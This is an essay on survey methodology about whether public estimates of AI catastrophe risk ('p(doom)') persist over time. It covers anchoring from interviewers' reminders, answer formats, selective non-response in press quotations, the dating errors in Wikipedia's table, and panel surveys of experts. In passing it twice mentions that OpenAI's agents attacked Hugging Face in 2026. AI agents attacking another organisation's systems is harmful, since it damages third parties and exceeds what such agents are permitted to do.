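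They found no sign that people were simply saying yes to everything or hiding changes to avoid further questions. But reminders can make people confirm something false. In an earlier German survey, some people heard an incorrect "previous answer" about welfare benefits. Eggs and Jäckle (2015), in *Dependent Interviewing and Sub-Optimal Responding*, found that a large proportion accepted it, especially those with complicated benefit histories. Interviewers can make this worse by turning the scripted question into a statement, much as Javid and Derbyshire did. Jäckle and Eckman cite a study of recorded interviews in which this happened often.

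Estimating p(doom) is harder than saying whether you receive a benefit, so a reminder of an earlier answer might have more influence. But a public figure probably knows their own well-known estimate well enough to notice a mistake. Hinton didn't just confirm the figure of one in ten when the Today interviewer mentioned it.

The invented example, with 100 speakers whose beliefs are unchanged and 100 whose beliefs have changed, can show when a reminder is useful.

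| Effect of the reminder | Unchanged beliefs, number repeated | Changed beliefs, number repeated | Likelihood ratio | Probability of unchanged belief after a repeat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No reminder | 90 | 65 | 1.38 | 58% |
| Mostly prevents careless answers | 98 | 66 | 1.48 | 60% |
| Also discourages people from reporting changes | 98 | 80 | 1.23 | 55% |

With facts such as employment, a reminder often works as in the second row. It helps people describe the same job in the same way, and someone with a new job will usually notice that the old answer is out of date. An opinion has no record to check it against, so people may not notice that theirs has drifted, and the reminder also gives them a reason to sound consistent. Answers about opinions can also differ through carelessness. Someone who vaguely thinks the risk is between 10% and 20% might say 10% in one interview and 20% in the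 next. But to learn whether a belief has survived, we need people whose beliefs have changed to say so, and a reminder may make that less likely.

Asking directly about change doesn't solve the problem either. In a British experiment that Jäckle and Eckman describe, people asked "Has this changed?" were more likely to say yes, but often then described the same situation as before. So a speaker who says her view of AI risk has or hasn't changed should also say what it is now.

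### Percentages or one in a million?

Even an interviewer who mentions no number chooses the form of the answer, and for small probabilities this choice can greatly affect the answer itself. The Forecasting Research Institute asked 912 college graduates for the probability of human extinction by 2100. It also asked superforecasters and experts on the relevant risks.

| Who answered, and how | Human extinction from any cause, median | Extinction caused by AI, median |
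|---|---|---|
| Experts, in percentages | 6% | 3% |
| Superforecasters, in percentages | 1% | 0.38% |
| Public, in percentages | 5% | 2% |
| Public, as odds, after seeing examples of unlikely events | 1 in 15 million | No higher than 1 in 15 million, if people were consistent |

In a follow-up survey of people from the same sample, the institute first gave examples of unlikely events and then asked for answers as odds. The public's median estimate for extinction from any cause fell from 5% to 1 in 15 million, a factor of 750,000. AI is only one possible cause of extinction, so a consistent person can't think extinction from AI is more likely than extinction in general. This is why the last entry in the table has an upper limit far below the original 2%.

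This doesn't show that the public believes the risk is 1 in 15 million. People with no definite view who want to say "very unlikely" may choose a small whole number when they answer in percentages and a number with many zeros when they answer in odds. The examples may also have lowered their answers. Because the institute changed the answer format and the examples at the same time, the comparison doesn't show how much each contributed.

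An employee of the institute, giving a personal opinion, thought the effect was probably weaker for the experts and superforecasters, because most of the experts had already formed views on these questions. That seems likely for Hinton and Amodei too. But interviewers almost always ask public figures for a percentage, and this alone could make answers look steadier than the beliefs behind them. Someone whose estimate fell from 1 in 100 to 1 in 10,000 might say "about 1%" both times, but might have mentioned the fall if asked for odds.

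Answers can also depend on whether the interviewer asks for a probability or for the value that matches a given probability. Tversky and Kahneman asked one group about 24 quantities, such as the air distance from New Delhi to Peking. For each, people named a value that they thought the true figure had only a 10% chance of exceeding, or of falling below. The researchers gave the group's median values to other people and asked how likely the true figure was to lie beyond them. Consistent answers would have been about 10%, but the second group's median answer was odds of 3 to 1 against, or 25%. Similarly, "By what year does the risk of catastrophe reach 10%?" and "What is the risk by 2036?" could get inconsistent answers, even from the same speaker on the same day.

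### An interview that raised the number

Interviewers can also lead a guest to give a new estimate. In an episode of the podcast Doom Debates released on 17 February 2026, host Liron Shapira spent about an hour discussing AI risk with Steven Bonnell, a political streamer known as Destiny. The transcript appears in Shapira's *Destiny Raises His P(Doom) At The End*.

Destiny first asked what outcome and period Shapira had in mind. He then put the chance of human extinction from AI or anything else at less than 1% over the next hundred years. Destiny later agreed that AI might be able to destroy humanity and needn't share human morality. Shapira then asked whether the risk was at least 1% in the next ten years, and Destiny said it was probably lower. He admitted that he was "literally just kind of vibing it out", because he hadn't yet seen anything that looked like a threat to humanity.

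Towards the end, Shapira asked "one last time" for his estimate, this time over twenty years and "based on our whole conversation". Destiny answered, "I'll up it to five percent". If the risk is the same every year, going from 1% over a century to 5% over twenty years raises the annual risk from about 0.01% to about 0.26%, roughly 25 times as much.

The wording of the last question invited Destiny to show that the conversation had made a difference. Shapira had also asked why he wouldn't say at least 1%, and had mentioned his own estimate of 50%. Hearing these numbers may have led Destiny to give a higher answer. Shapira called 5% the lower edge of the "sane zone" only after Destiny had chosen it, so that remark can't explain the choice.

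Destiny may also have had good reason to raise his number, since the new one fits his other answers much better than the old one did. Before the final question, he had guessed that there was a 15–25% chance of a major warning event in the next five to ten years, and a 90% chance that people would get AI under control after such an event. Multiplying the chance of the event by the remaining 10% gives a risk of 1.5–2.5%, which is already higher than his first estimate for a whole century. Extending it to twenty years would bring it closer to 5%.

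But when Shapira asked where he now stood, Destiny said that conceptually things were "still pretty much there". He may have worked out a number for the first time rather than changed his mind. Talking about a subject can also make people think about it, and *Monitoring Attitudes Over Time* (2025) examines whether repeated survey interviews change people's attitudes in this way. If that happened here, the interview partly created the belief it recorded.

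Destiny was unusually free to revise his estimate, since he had read little about AI risk and had no well-known number to defend. Shapira has discussed on another podcast why his guests, with one exception, never change their minds. A better test of Destiny's new estimate would be for someone else to ask him the same twenty-year question a few months later, without mentioning the 5%.

He also said that if he saw "some kind of hacking event" or a physically destructive one, his p(doom) would probably go up by 20 or 30 points almost instantly. Five months later, OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face. An interviewer would learn more by asking whether this was the kind of event he had meant, and then asking for his estimate, than by asking whether he still said 5%.

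### Asking without supplying a number

An interviewer can specify the event, the period and any assumptions about what governments will do, and leave the number to the speaker. For example, the interviewer could ask, "What do you think is the probability that AI will have caused the death of all humans by the end of 2050?" The speaker should be free to answer with a percentage, odds or "I don't know". If the speaker gives a range, the interviewer can ask which part of it is most likely.

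A speaker like Hinton will remember his usual range even if nobody mentions it. Tversky and Kahneman found that people can also anchor on numbers they produce themselves. They gave students five seconds to estimate the product of the numbers from 1 to 8, which is 40,320. The median guess was 512 when the list began with 1 and 2,250 when it began with 8, probably because students based their guesses on the first few multiplications.

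An interviewer can reduce the influence of a well-known estimate by first asking about its parts, such as how likely superintelligence is by 2050 and how likely human extinction would be if it arrived. Multiplying the answers gives an estimate that the speaker may never have stated in public. If someone says 80% and 40%, the product is 32%, and the interviewer can ask how that fits with their public p(doom) of 15%. The mismatch makes the speaker think about the question again, though it doesn't prove that 32% is their real belief, since people may also guess badly at the parts.

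An interviewer can still use the speaker's old number after getting a new one. In one version of dependent interviewing, survey researchers ask the original question again, compare the answers, and ask about any difference. With p(doom), an interviewer should also follow up when the answers match, by asking, "You said 15% in 2023 as well. What made you raise or lower it along the way?"

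## Who is asked again, and who stops giving numbers?

Even a well-worded question gets answers only from people whom an interviewer chooses to ask and who agree to respond. If the missing answers would have differed systematically from the recorded ones, the public record can mislead us even when everyone in it tells the truth. Survey researchers call this problem selective non-response. With p(doom), an answer may be missing because the speaker declined to give one or because nobody asked.

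### Twenty people and ten answers

Suppose 20 people all estimated AI risk at 20% in 2023. By 2026, ten still believe 20% and the other ten have come down to 5%, so the average belief is now 12.5%.

Reporters then look for people to comment on AI and extinction. They tend to call those who still sound alarmed, and most of the people who now believe 5% have moved on to other subjects. Eight of the first ten are quoted again, but only two of the second ten. All ten sincerely report what they now believe. Their estimates average 17%, and 80% of the people quoted haven't changed their minds.

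The size of the error depends on how much likelier the unchanged people are to appear again:

odds of "unchanged" in the record = true odds × (chance of a new quotation if unchanged ÷ chance if changed)

The true odds that a person's belief stayed the same are 1 to 1. People whose beliefs stayed the same had an 80% chance of being quoted, and the others had a 20% chance, so the odds in the record are 4 to 1, or 80%. Losing half of the group doesn't bias the record by itself. If reporters had quoted five people from each half, the record would have shown 50% unchanged, and the average would also have been right.

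If one of the eight says 20% again, we can still believe her, but it would be a mistake to treat the eight as typical of everyone who said 20% in 2023.

### How much can the ten answers prove?

A reader who sees only the ten answers doesn't know how likely each kind of person was to appear. The economist Charles Manski proposed in 1989 that we work out every result the missing answers would allow. Dominitz and Manski (2024), in *Using Total Margin of Error to Account for Non-Sampling Error*, apply the method to election polls:

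lowest possible share = share among those who answered × response rate

highest possible share = lowest possible share + share who didn't answer

In the example, the lowest possible share of unchanged people is 0.8 × 0.5, or 40%, and the highest is 40% + 50%, or 90%. We know of eight unchanged people out of 20, and the ten missing people could add anything from none to ten more. The same ten answers fit very different groups:

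| Unchanged people among the 20 | Share of them in the record | Share of the changed people in the record |
|---|---|---|
| 18 | 8 of 18 (44%) | 2 of 2 (100%) |
| 16 | 8 of 16 (50%) | 2 of 4 (50%) |
| 10 | 8 of 10 (80%) | 2 of 10 (20%) |
| 8 | 8 of 8 (100%) | 2 of 12 (17%) |

The gap between the lowest and highest possible shares always equals the share of people who didn't answer. If 1,000 of the original 2,000 people answered, the gap would be 50 percentage points.

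The average belief is even harder to determine. A missing person could believe anything from 0% to 100%, so the true average could be anywhere from 8.5% to 58.5%. The upper limit would fall to 18.5% if we had good reason to think that nobody in the group had become more worried, but the ten answers can't provide that reason.

These worst-case bounds can seem absurdly cautious. According to *A First Course in Causal Inference* (2023), the statistician William Cochran used the idea for surveys with missing data in 1953, then abandoned it because the results were often so conservative. A poll that Dominitz and Manski discuss shows how wide the bounds can be. In the summer of 2024, pollsters for the New York Times and Siena College called more than 113,000 voters and got answers from 1,532. About 54% of those who chose between the two main candidates preferred Donald Trump. Because the response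 rate was under 1.4%, the worst-case bounds on his support are about 1% and 99%.

Few people would accept that we learn so little from the poll, since it would be very strange if all the silent voters preferred the same candidate. We know much less about why people drop out of the AI debate. *Testing for Restricted Stochastic Dominance under Survey Nonresponse with Panel Data* (2024) describes worst-case bounds as a summary of "what the data, and only the data, say", and calls it implausible that nonresponse to voluntary surveys is random. A press interview is voluntary for both the journalist and the person interviewed, so it is at least as doubtful that people are missing from interviews at random.

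Dominitz and Manski recommend the midpoint of the bounds for anyone who has to give a single figure. In the example the midpoint is 65%, which can be wrong by at most 25 points, while the 80% in the record could be wrong by as much as 40.

### When the missing people are more worried

The same selection could hide a rise in worry. If the ten people who changed their estimates had raised them to 40%, the true average would be 30%. But if the press quoted eight people who hadn't changed and two who had, the published estimates would average 24%, and 80% of them would again be unchanged.

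This pattern could arise if people who become more worried avoid the subject while they work for an AI company. Hinton's departure from Google gives this idea some support. Fortune (2023) reported in May that he had retired so that he could speak more freely, and that he had recently changed his views about how well AI systems could reason. He was probably worried for some time before the public heard much about it. At 75, he also had less to lose by leaving than a researcher with a career ahead of her. We would not expect to hear from someone with the same worries who stayed.

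Simon Fraser University's *Published p(doom) estimates, grouped by epistemic position* tries to allow for such pressures by flagging people who lead or co-founded companies that build the most advanced AI systems. It describes the flag as an observation about "professional constraints", not an accusation of dishonesty. The flag helps with people who have given estimates, but the chart is based on published statements, so it can't include an employee who never gave a number.

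However, when someone gives a p(doom) after leaving a company, that alone isn't evidence that the company had stopped them from giving one while they worked there. For example, the AI safety researcher Alex Turner gave a p(doom) of 25% after resigning from Google DeepMind, in a conversation Shapira published as *Google DeepMind AI Safety Researcher Who Just RESIGNED Says P(Doom) is 25%*. He said he left because of the company's contract with the Pentagon, which in his view lacked binding limits on autonomous weapons and mass surveillance.

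Interviewers could also favour people who have changed their minds, because a change of mind makes a better story than an unchanged view. If interviewers had quoted two of the unchanged people in the example and eight of the changed ones, only 20% of the people quoted would have kept their view.

### Whom did MIT Technology Review ask?

Twenty people told the journalist Garrison Lovely that GPT-5's poor reception hadn't shaken their commitment, in interviews for a piece MIT Technology Review published in December 2025. These interviews are the best evidence so far that concern outlasted a setback, but whether they represent everyone who was worried in 2023 depends on how Lovely picked his subjects.

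Lovely writes in his newsletter, Obsolete, that the aim was to question "some of the movement's biggest names". He had planned a feature article, but it turned into a collection of interviews. He couldn't fit everyone's in, and he edited those he included for length.

This is a sensible way to find out what a movement's leaders think, but it excludes the people who would count most against the claim that concern has lasted. A researcher who was prominent in 2023 and had concluded by 2025 that the danger was small would probably no longer be one of the movement's biggest names. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the movement had 50 worried leaders in 2023 and that 15 have since lost their concern and left. If Lovely had chosen any 20 of the remaining 35, he would have found all of them still concerned, although 30% of the original group were not.

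The interviews are much better evidence about how the people who stayed have changed. For example, most of their timelines have lengthened slightly. "Thank God we have more time," said the researcher Jeffrey Ladish. Opponents were already mocking the movement for predicting that human-level AI was very close, so longer timelines were awkward to admit, which makes the admission more credible. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, told Lovely that the case for concern "isn't about imminence". If the others reasoned as he did, they could predict later dates without becoming less committed.

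To learn how many people had lost their concern, Lovely would have had to start from a list of names made in 2023 and try to reach everyone on it, including those who had left the field.

### Wikipedia's table of 39 people

A person can stay on a public list of estimates without giving any more interviews. The best-known list is the table in Wikipedia's article on p(doom). The 29 November 2026 version lists 39 people, each with a figure and most with a date.

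| Date on the entry | People |
|---|---|
| 2022 | 1 |
| 2023 | 6 |
| 2024 | 7 |
| 2025 | 11 |
| 2026 | 5 |
| No date | 9 |

Only five of the 39 estimates, or 13%, date from the year in which a reader would be consulting the table. They belong to the computer scientist Scott Aaronson, the developer of 15.ai, Destiny, Hubinger and Geoffrey Irving, a researcher who has worked at OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Britain's AI Safety Institute. Only two of the five entries indicate how the person's view compares with an earlier one. The developer of 15.ai wrote that his view hadn't changed much, and Destiny raised his estimate. Going by the table and its notes alone, the share of people whose views stayed much the same could be anywhere from about 3%, if everyone else's view changed, to about 97%, if no one else's did.

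Even the dates can be misleading. Legg's range of 5–50% is dated 23 May 2025, but it comes from an online interview in May 2011, more than eleven years before ChatGPT was released. The 2025 date is when an editor looked up the page, and a reader who trusted it would think Legg answered after ChatGPT. The date for the investor Marc Andreessen's estimate of 0% seems to have a similar but smaller error. It is given as June 2024, but the source appears to be a New Yorker article from March of that year, which an editor retrieved in June.

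A person's entry can be out of date even when interviewers have kept asking. Hinton's entry gives his two answers to METR from June 2024. He has answered the question at least five times since, including in the BBC interview that Harford quotes, but the table has none of those answers.

Some of the entries aren't really estimates. Holden Karnofsky, who used to run the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, is listed at 10–90%. In the 2022 post behind this entry, he imagined that someone would develop transformative AI very soon, and said he had little sympathy for anyone who put the odds of an AI takeover in that situation below 10% or above 90%. He was criticising other people's overconfidence, and his own estimate could have been anywhere in that range.

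### How an old figure gets a new date

Wikipedia's editors give each person one row, so they remove a person's older estimate when they add a newer one. Copies of earlier versions on other websites still show some of the removed estimates.

Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, wrote in November 2023 that his p(doom) was "around 0.1". A copy of the table on the website Sizzltek, from about August 2025, still cited that post for his entry. The November 2026 table has 12%, from an interview he gave that August. The difference may mean nothing, since "around 0.1" could easily include 12%. But a reader of the current table can't compare the two figures, because it no longer includes the first one.

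Amodei's entry has a more serious problem. In the Sizzltek copy, its source was an October 2023 post in which Shapira gave Amodei's p(doom) as 10–25%. By November 2026, editors had replaced that post with a September 2025 Axios report, and the entry had the report's date. The range was still 10–25%, although Amodei had given Axios only the 25% figure. The table therefore makes him look as if he had repeated a two-year-old range, apparently because editors updated a footnote.

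Names also disappear. A mid-2025 copy on PrivacyTools lists a talk by Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error. Sutton isn't in the November 2026 table. If the talk was the reference for an entry on him, an editor removed that entry, and we can't tell from the removal whether he still gives estimates.

Journalists and campaigners then pass the figures on. On 16 September 2026, *Stop trusting the extinction math* (Shendruk, 2026) printed estimates from Altman (OpenAI's chief executive), Amodei, Musk, Hendrycks and Eliezer Yudkowsky without dates. All five match Wikipedia's figures, so they probably came from there. Hendrycks's "more than 80%" was nearly three years old by then. Musk's "10–30%" is undated on Wikipedia too, and its upper end is higher than any risk he gave on the four occasions in 2024 and 2025 described earlier.

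The date of an estimate matters if we want to know what Hendrycks thinks now, because we can't tell from his 2023 estimate whether he has changed his mind since. Shendruk would probably say that dates make no difference, because she argues that p(doom) is "a hunch with a percent sign", however recent it is. That is a reasonable objection to using p(doom) to judge how dangerous AI is.

An estimate can also change when others quote it. Hubinger had put the risk above 10% "within the next decade", which runs to 2036, but Shendruk describes it as a risk that AI will destroy us by 2030. In a September 2026 article, Axios wrote that Musk had put the risk "as high as 20%", which is the top of his usual range. In another article the same week, Axios wrote "around 20%", which sounds like his best guess.

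Lists that show the year of each quotation are more useful. The campaign page by If Anyone Builds It quotes Daniel Kokotajlo, lead author of the forecast *AI 2027*, as saying in 2023 that AI doom was 70% likely. Wikipedia lists his estimate as 70–80% in April 2025. Neither list has both answers, but together they suggest that he was about as worried in 2025 as he had been nearly two years earlier. Lovely also interviewed Kokotajlo, so he is the sort of worried and articulate person reporters keep calling.

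### Refusals and missing numbers

When someone gave a figure in 2023 and we have no later one, usually all we know is that nobody has published a second figure. That doesn't show that she is hiding something, such as a change of mind or a loss of nerve.

Yudkowsky is the clearest example of someone who has objected to giving a number at all. He co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which has long warned about AI, and co-wrote the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. In an exchange reproduced in *Yudkowsky on “Don’t use p(doom)”*, he complained that people treat a p(doom) like "some sort of weird astrological sign", and that this doesn't help them think about the factual questions behind it. A commenter replied that Yudkowsky had encouraged the habit himself in an earlier essay that measured humanity's chances in log-odds (the logarithm of the odds). He answered that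 the essay was about changes in the log-odds and "at no point tried to give an absolute number".

His distinction makes sense, because someone can think that a treaty would double the odds of survival without saying whether they would go from 1 in 1,000 to 2 in 1,000 or from 1 in 4 to 1 in 2. He objects to the measure, so his objection isn't evidence that he has become less worried. Wikipedia nevertheless lists his estimate as more than 95%, without a date, and Shendruk reprinted the figure. A reader of either table wouldn't learn that he dislikes the question.

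Two company heads answered in words, and Wikipedia editors turned their answers into numbers. Altman called the risk "big enough to take seriously", and Demis Hassabis, the chief executive of Google DeepMind, called it "worth researching really carefully". Wikipedia's table lists both as ">0%". Each entry will stay correct however much that man's view changes, unless he decides there is no risk at all.

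Christiano joined OpenAI's board and its safety committee in September 2026. Axios quotes him as writing that if we build superintelligence "without more robust alignment", he expects us to lose control of it permanently, and that most people could then die. The quoted statement has no percentage, but the article doesn't report that anyone asked him for one or that he refused, so we can't conclude that his new position made him avoid giving one. "I expect" suggests that he thinks permanent loss of control is more likely than not if alignment doesn't improve. We can't compare this with his 46% from 2023 without knowing how likely he thinks it is that alignment will improve in time.

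Wikipedia still lists the 20% estimate Bengio gave in July 2023. He hasn't stopped speaking publicly, since Lovely interviewed him in 2025. He may have given a newer figure that no editor added, or interviewers may have asked him about other things.

David Sacks and Sriram Krishnan, two White House officials, had declared that events had proved the doomers wrong. Lovely asked both to comment for his article, and neither replied. We don't know whether Christiano or Bengio also left a request unanswered, and we don't know why Sacks and Krishnan did. People who have lost credibility or allies by giving a number may well stop giving numbers, but that explanation needs evidence in each case.

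A single missing answer may mean very little. The Federal Reserve Bank of Philadelphia runs the Survey of Professional Forecasters, which has asked economists for predictions every quarter for decades. *Assessing the Temporal Variation of Macroeconomic Forecasts* (Engelberg, Manski and Williams, 2009) examined who took part from 1992 to 2006. Between their first and last appearances, forecasters who missed one survey had a 50% chance of answering the next. The bank's staff didn't know why people skipped surveys, but guessed that workload and holidays were reasons.

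### New people change the average too

People join and leave the discussion, which can change the average estimate even if nobody changes their mind. Engelberg and colleagues illustrate this with four imaginary forecasters. Two expect inflation of 4% and two expect 2%, so their average is 3%. Three months later, all four still expect the same inflation, but one doesn't answer. The average rises to 3.3% if the missing forecaster expected 2%, and falls to 2.7% if they expected 4%. New arrivals can move the average in the same way.

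The group answering the real survey changes a lot. About 34 forecasters answered in a typical quarter. A year later, about nine of them did not answer and about ten others did. When the bank announced in early 2008 that forecasters expected much weaker growth than three months before, 42 people had answered both times, six only the first time and eight only the second. Engelberg and colleagues point out that, at the extreme, the six might all have been optimists and the eight all pessimists.

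Comparing years in Wikipedia's table would be much more misleading, because the table has only one row for each person, so each year's estimates come from different people. If we take the middle of each range and ignore signs such as "more than", the median falls from 35% for the six estimates from 2023 to 10% for the five from 2026. That drop doesn't show that anyone became less worried. The estimates also don't all concern the same event, as Irving's 50% assumes that someone builds superintelligence.

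Whether newcomers raise or lower the average depends on why they join the debate. If most join because they have become alarmed, the average will rise even if nobody already in the debate changes their estimate. The mathematician Jacob Tsimerman announced in the summer of 2026, straight after receiving a Fields Medal, that he was giving up mathematical research for AI safety, partly because he was very worried that AI could kill us all. His colleague Timothy Gowers joined for a different reason. In *How worried should we be about extinction risk from AI?*, Gowers (2026) writes that until recently climate change had been his "anxiety of choice". He agreed to advise Tsimerman's new institute because he didn't know how worried he ought to be.

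When Lovely asked Hinton what had happened in the last few years, Hinton said the biggest change was that people who are "hard to dismiss" were now calling the technology dangerous, and he named Eric Schmidt, the former chief executive of Google. He didn't mention a change in his own estimate. More warnings from such people would be evidence of how far concern has spread, but not of whether those who gave the first warnings still believe them.

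The obvious remedy is to compare only people who answered both times, but there may be very few of them. In 2004, staff at the Philadelphia survey considered building a group of forecasters who had answered every questionnaire since the start of 1999, but there were none.

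## What evidence would show whether beliefs changed?

Researchers who run a survey can decide in advance whom to ask, how often to ask them and who will see the answers. These decisions can remove several doubts about repeated p(doom) figures, although no design removes them all. Nobody can go back and collect the missing answers from people whom journalists stopped interviewing after 2023.

An anonymous survey removes most of the risk to a speaker's reputation. A researcher who said 15% in 2023 can say 40% in 2026 without worrying about her employer if nobody can connect the new answer to her. But she may still stick to 15% because she remembers saying it. In Deutsch and Gerard's line-judging experiment, even students who wrote their answers on a pad that nobody else would see stuck to them more than students who wrote nothing.

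A panel is a survey that asks the same people the same questions at several dates, so it shows who has changed and by how much. But some people drop out, and those who have lost interest in AI risk may be the most likely to do so. Those who stay may remember their earlier answers, or be reminded of them if the survey uses dependent interviewing.

A repeated cross-section uses the same questions with a new sample each time. Respondents have no earlier survey answer to defend and can't drop out between rounds. However, it can't show whose beliefs changed. If 50 of 100 researchers moved from 5% to 20% while the other 50 moved from 20% to 5%, two random samples would show about the same average, 12.5%, even though everyone's estimate had changed.

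| Design | Fear for reputation | Commitment to an old answer | Missing people | Changes in individuals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Press interviews | Remains | Remains, often with a reminder | Nobody counts them | Visible only if someone asks again |
| Anonymous panel | Mostly gone | Remains | Organisers can count the dropouts | Visible |
| Anonymous repeated cross-section | Mostly gone | Remains only for people who gave a number elsewhere | Some refuse in every round | Invisible |

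### The same median in 2016, 2022 and 2023

AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley, runs a repeated cross-sectional survey of researchers who have recently published at leading AI venues. According to its methods *FAQ*, it ran the survey in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, by Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, reports the 2022 and 2023 results without respondents' names. The survey had 738 participants in the summer of 2022 and 2,778 in October 2023, after the organisers widened it from two venues to six.

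In one question, respondents assume that someone will eventually build machines that do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. They then divide 100% probability among five long-run outcomes for humanity, from "extremely good" to "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)".

| | 2022 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Median probability of an extremely bad outcome | 5% | 5% |
| Average probability of an extremely bad outcome | 14% | 9% |
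| Share of respondents who gave it at least 10% | 48% | 38% |
| Year by which such machines have a 50% chance of being feasible | 2060 | 2047 |

The median was also 5% in 2016. The average fell by more than a third between 2022 and 2023, but someone who looked only at the median could have concluded that AI researchers' concern hadn't changed in seven years.

A steady median for a group is weak evidence that its members' beliefs are steady, because the median depends only on the person in the middle. If 40 people say 1%, 20 say 5% and 40 say 30%, the median is 5% and the average is 13.4%. If the 40 most worried people then all come down to 20%, the average drops to 9.4%, but the median is still 5%.

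On average, the 2023 respondents gave a lower probability of an extremely bad outcome than the 2022 respondents had. This is surprising because, between the two surveys, OpenAI released ChatGPT and GPT-4, and well-known researchers began to give high p(doom) figures in public. The 2023 respondents clearly noticed the progress, since they expected machines that can do everything 13 years earlier than the 2022 respondents had. Anyone who judged the mood of the field in 2023 by its most quoted members would probably have guessed that the average probability had risen.

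This doesn't prove that individual researchers became less worried. The two rounds had different samples, and the average probability of extremely good outcomes fell slightly too, so the 2023 respondents may have been more reluctant to put much weight on either extreme. The four new venues probably don't explain the difference, because Grace and colleagues found that researchers who published there held similar opinions to the others. Most groups of researchers also responded at similar rates, but the organisers could only compare groups by traits they could observe, so we can't tell whether worried people were more likely to respond than unworried people from the same group.

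The wording of the question matters about as much as the year. Each respondent in 2023 also got one of three more direct questions about AI causing human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of power. The share who gave at least 10% was 41%, 47% or 51%, depending on the version. That ten-point spread within a single month is as large as the fall from 48% to 38% between 2022 and 2023. The fall is better evidence of a change than the spread might suggest, because the organisers kept the wording of that question the same. But someone who compared the 48% from 2022 with the 47% from a differently worded question in 2023 could have concluded that nothing had changed.

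These surveys are the clearest case of researchers repeating a question about catastrophic AI risk over several years, but they can't show whether the concern seen in 2023 lasted until 2026. Even the 2024 round came well before the events that prompted public figures to repeat their estimates in September 2026.

### A panel that hasn't yet repeated its risk question

The Forecasting Research Institute has surveyed AI experts, superforecasters and members of the public every month since June 2025. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025), which describes the project, reports that experts spent a median of 44 minutes on each of the first three surveys. They also wrote more than 460,000 words to explain their forecasts. A written explanation can show whether a forecaster thought about new evidence, which a number alone can't.

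The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) compares the answers of 264 experts and superforecasters who answered the same question twice, nine months apart, the second time in April and May 2026. Panellists gave a probability for each level on a scale of AI's effect on society by 2040. Level 7 is a technology of the decade, like credit cards, level 8 a technology of the century, like electricity, and level 9 a technology of the millennium, like agriculture.

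Experts' average expected level rose from 7.86 to 8.06, and superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89. Some people changed their answers more than those averages suggest, with 15% of the 264 going up and 11% going down by more than a whole level. A repeated cross-section would have shown the small rise in the averages but missed most of the movement in both directions.

The other 74% stayed within one level of their earlier answer, but this is a generous definition of staying the same, since one level is the difference between electricity and agriculture. Like Hinton's range of 10–20%, the category leaves room for a serious change of mind. The Institute also found that the share of experts who thought level 8 most likely rose from 38% to 53%, so at least 15% of the experts must have changed their minds about which level was most likely. Some of them may well be among the 74%.

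The answers to this question show that informed people revise their views on AI within nine months, but not whether they revise their p(doom), because a technology can be as important as electricity without being dangerous.

The panel estimated the probability of AI catastrophes in its next survey, which ran from 19 May to 10 June 2026. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) counts an event as a catastrophe if it kills more than a tenth of humanity within five years. The survey asked for one probability if AI progresses slowly until 2030 and another if it progresses rapidly.

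| Median expert's probability of an AI catastrophe | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| If AI progress is slow | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| If AI progress is rapid | 1% | 5% | 10% |

The Institute published no earlier answers to these questions from the same panellists, so the panel can't yet show whether anyone's estimate of catastrophic risk has changed.

The survey could become very useful if the Institute repeats it. It closed a month before OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, so a second round would show how the same people responded to the attack. Asking separately about slow and rapid progress would also help to explain any change. For example, someone who puts the risk for the century at 2% under slow progress and 10% under rapid progress, and thinks the two equally likely, has an overall estimate of 6%. If she comes to think that rapid progress is 80% likely, her overall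 estimate rises to 8.4%, though she thinks each scenario is as dangerous as before. If her 10% rises to 20% instead, she has changed her mind about the danger itself. A single p(doom) would rise in both cases without showing which belief had changed.

### Months of argument and little agreement

The best evidence that beliefs about AI risk can persist comes from two studies in which people spent weeks or months arguing about them.

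From June to October 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute ran a tournament in which 80 superforecasters and 89 experts predicted threats to humanity. According to the Institute's *Results from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*, they worked through four stages, with incentives to predict accurately and to write explanations that improved other people's forecasts. Teams competed for money, as Astral Codex Ten's *The Extinction Tournament* describes. *Forecasting existential risks* (Karger 2023) reports "minimal convergence of beliefs", although estimates should have moved closer together if people only needed better arguments and a reason to take them seriously. At the end, the median AI expert gave a 12% chance of an AI catastrophe by 2100, and the median superforecaster gave about 2%.

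Some readers suspected that the two sides hadn't talked to each other enough, so the Institute brought together 22 people for a second attempt in April and May 2023. In *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues call this an adversarial collaboration, meaning that opponents work together to find out why they disagree. Eleven participants were sceptics who had put the risk of extinction from AI below 1% in the tournament. The organisers expected the other eleven, mostly AI safety researchers and people who study AI more broadly, to put the risk of an existential catastrophe above 10%.

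All 22 participants estimated the probability of the same event, an existential catastrophe caused by AI before 2100. This meant human extinction, or a collapse that kept the world's population below a million or its yearly output below $1 trillion for at least a million years. Over eight weeks they debated on a forum, and every fortnight each had a video call with an opponent and tried to summarise that person's views. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the median worried participant spent 31.

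| Group | Median, start | Median, end | Average, start | Average, end | Who changed their number |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 11 worried participants | 25% | 20% | 28.4% | 23.8% | 6 lowered it, nobody raised it |
| 11 sceptics | 0.10% | 0.12% | 0.54% | 0.46% | 5 raised it, 4 lowered it, 1 corrected a typing error |

At the end of the study, the median worried participant still thought the catastrophe more than 150 times as likely as the median sceptic did. The definition was precise and both groups could summarise their opponents' arguments well, so the gap can't be explained by people misunderstanding the question or never having heard the other side. Fear for their reputations is also an unlikely explanation, because Rosenberg and colleagues gave everyone an alias and changed British spellings in quotations so that nobody could recognise the writers. Some people evidently do keep believing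 that AI risk is high, or that it is low, after thinking hard about it.

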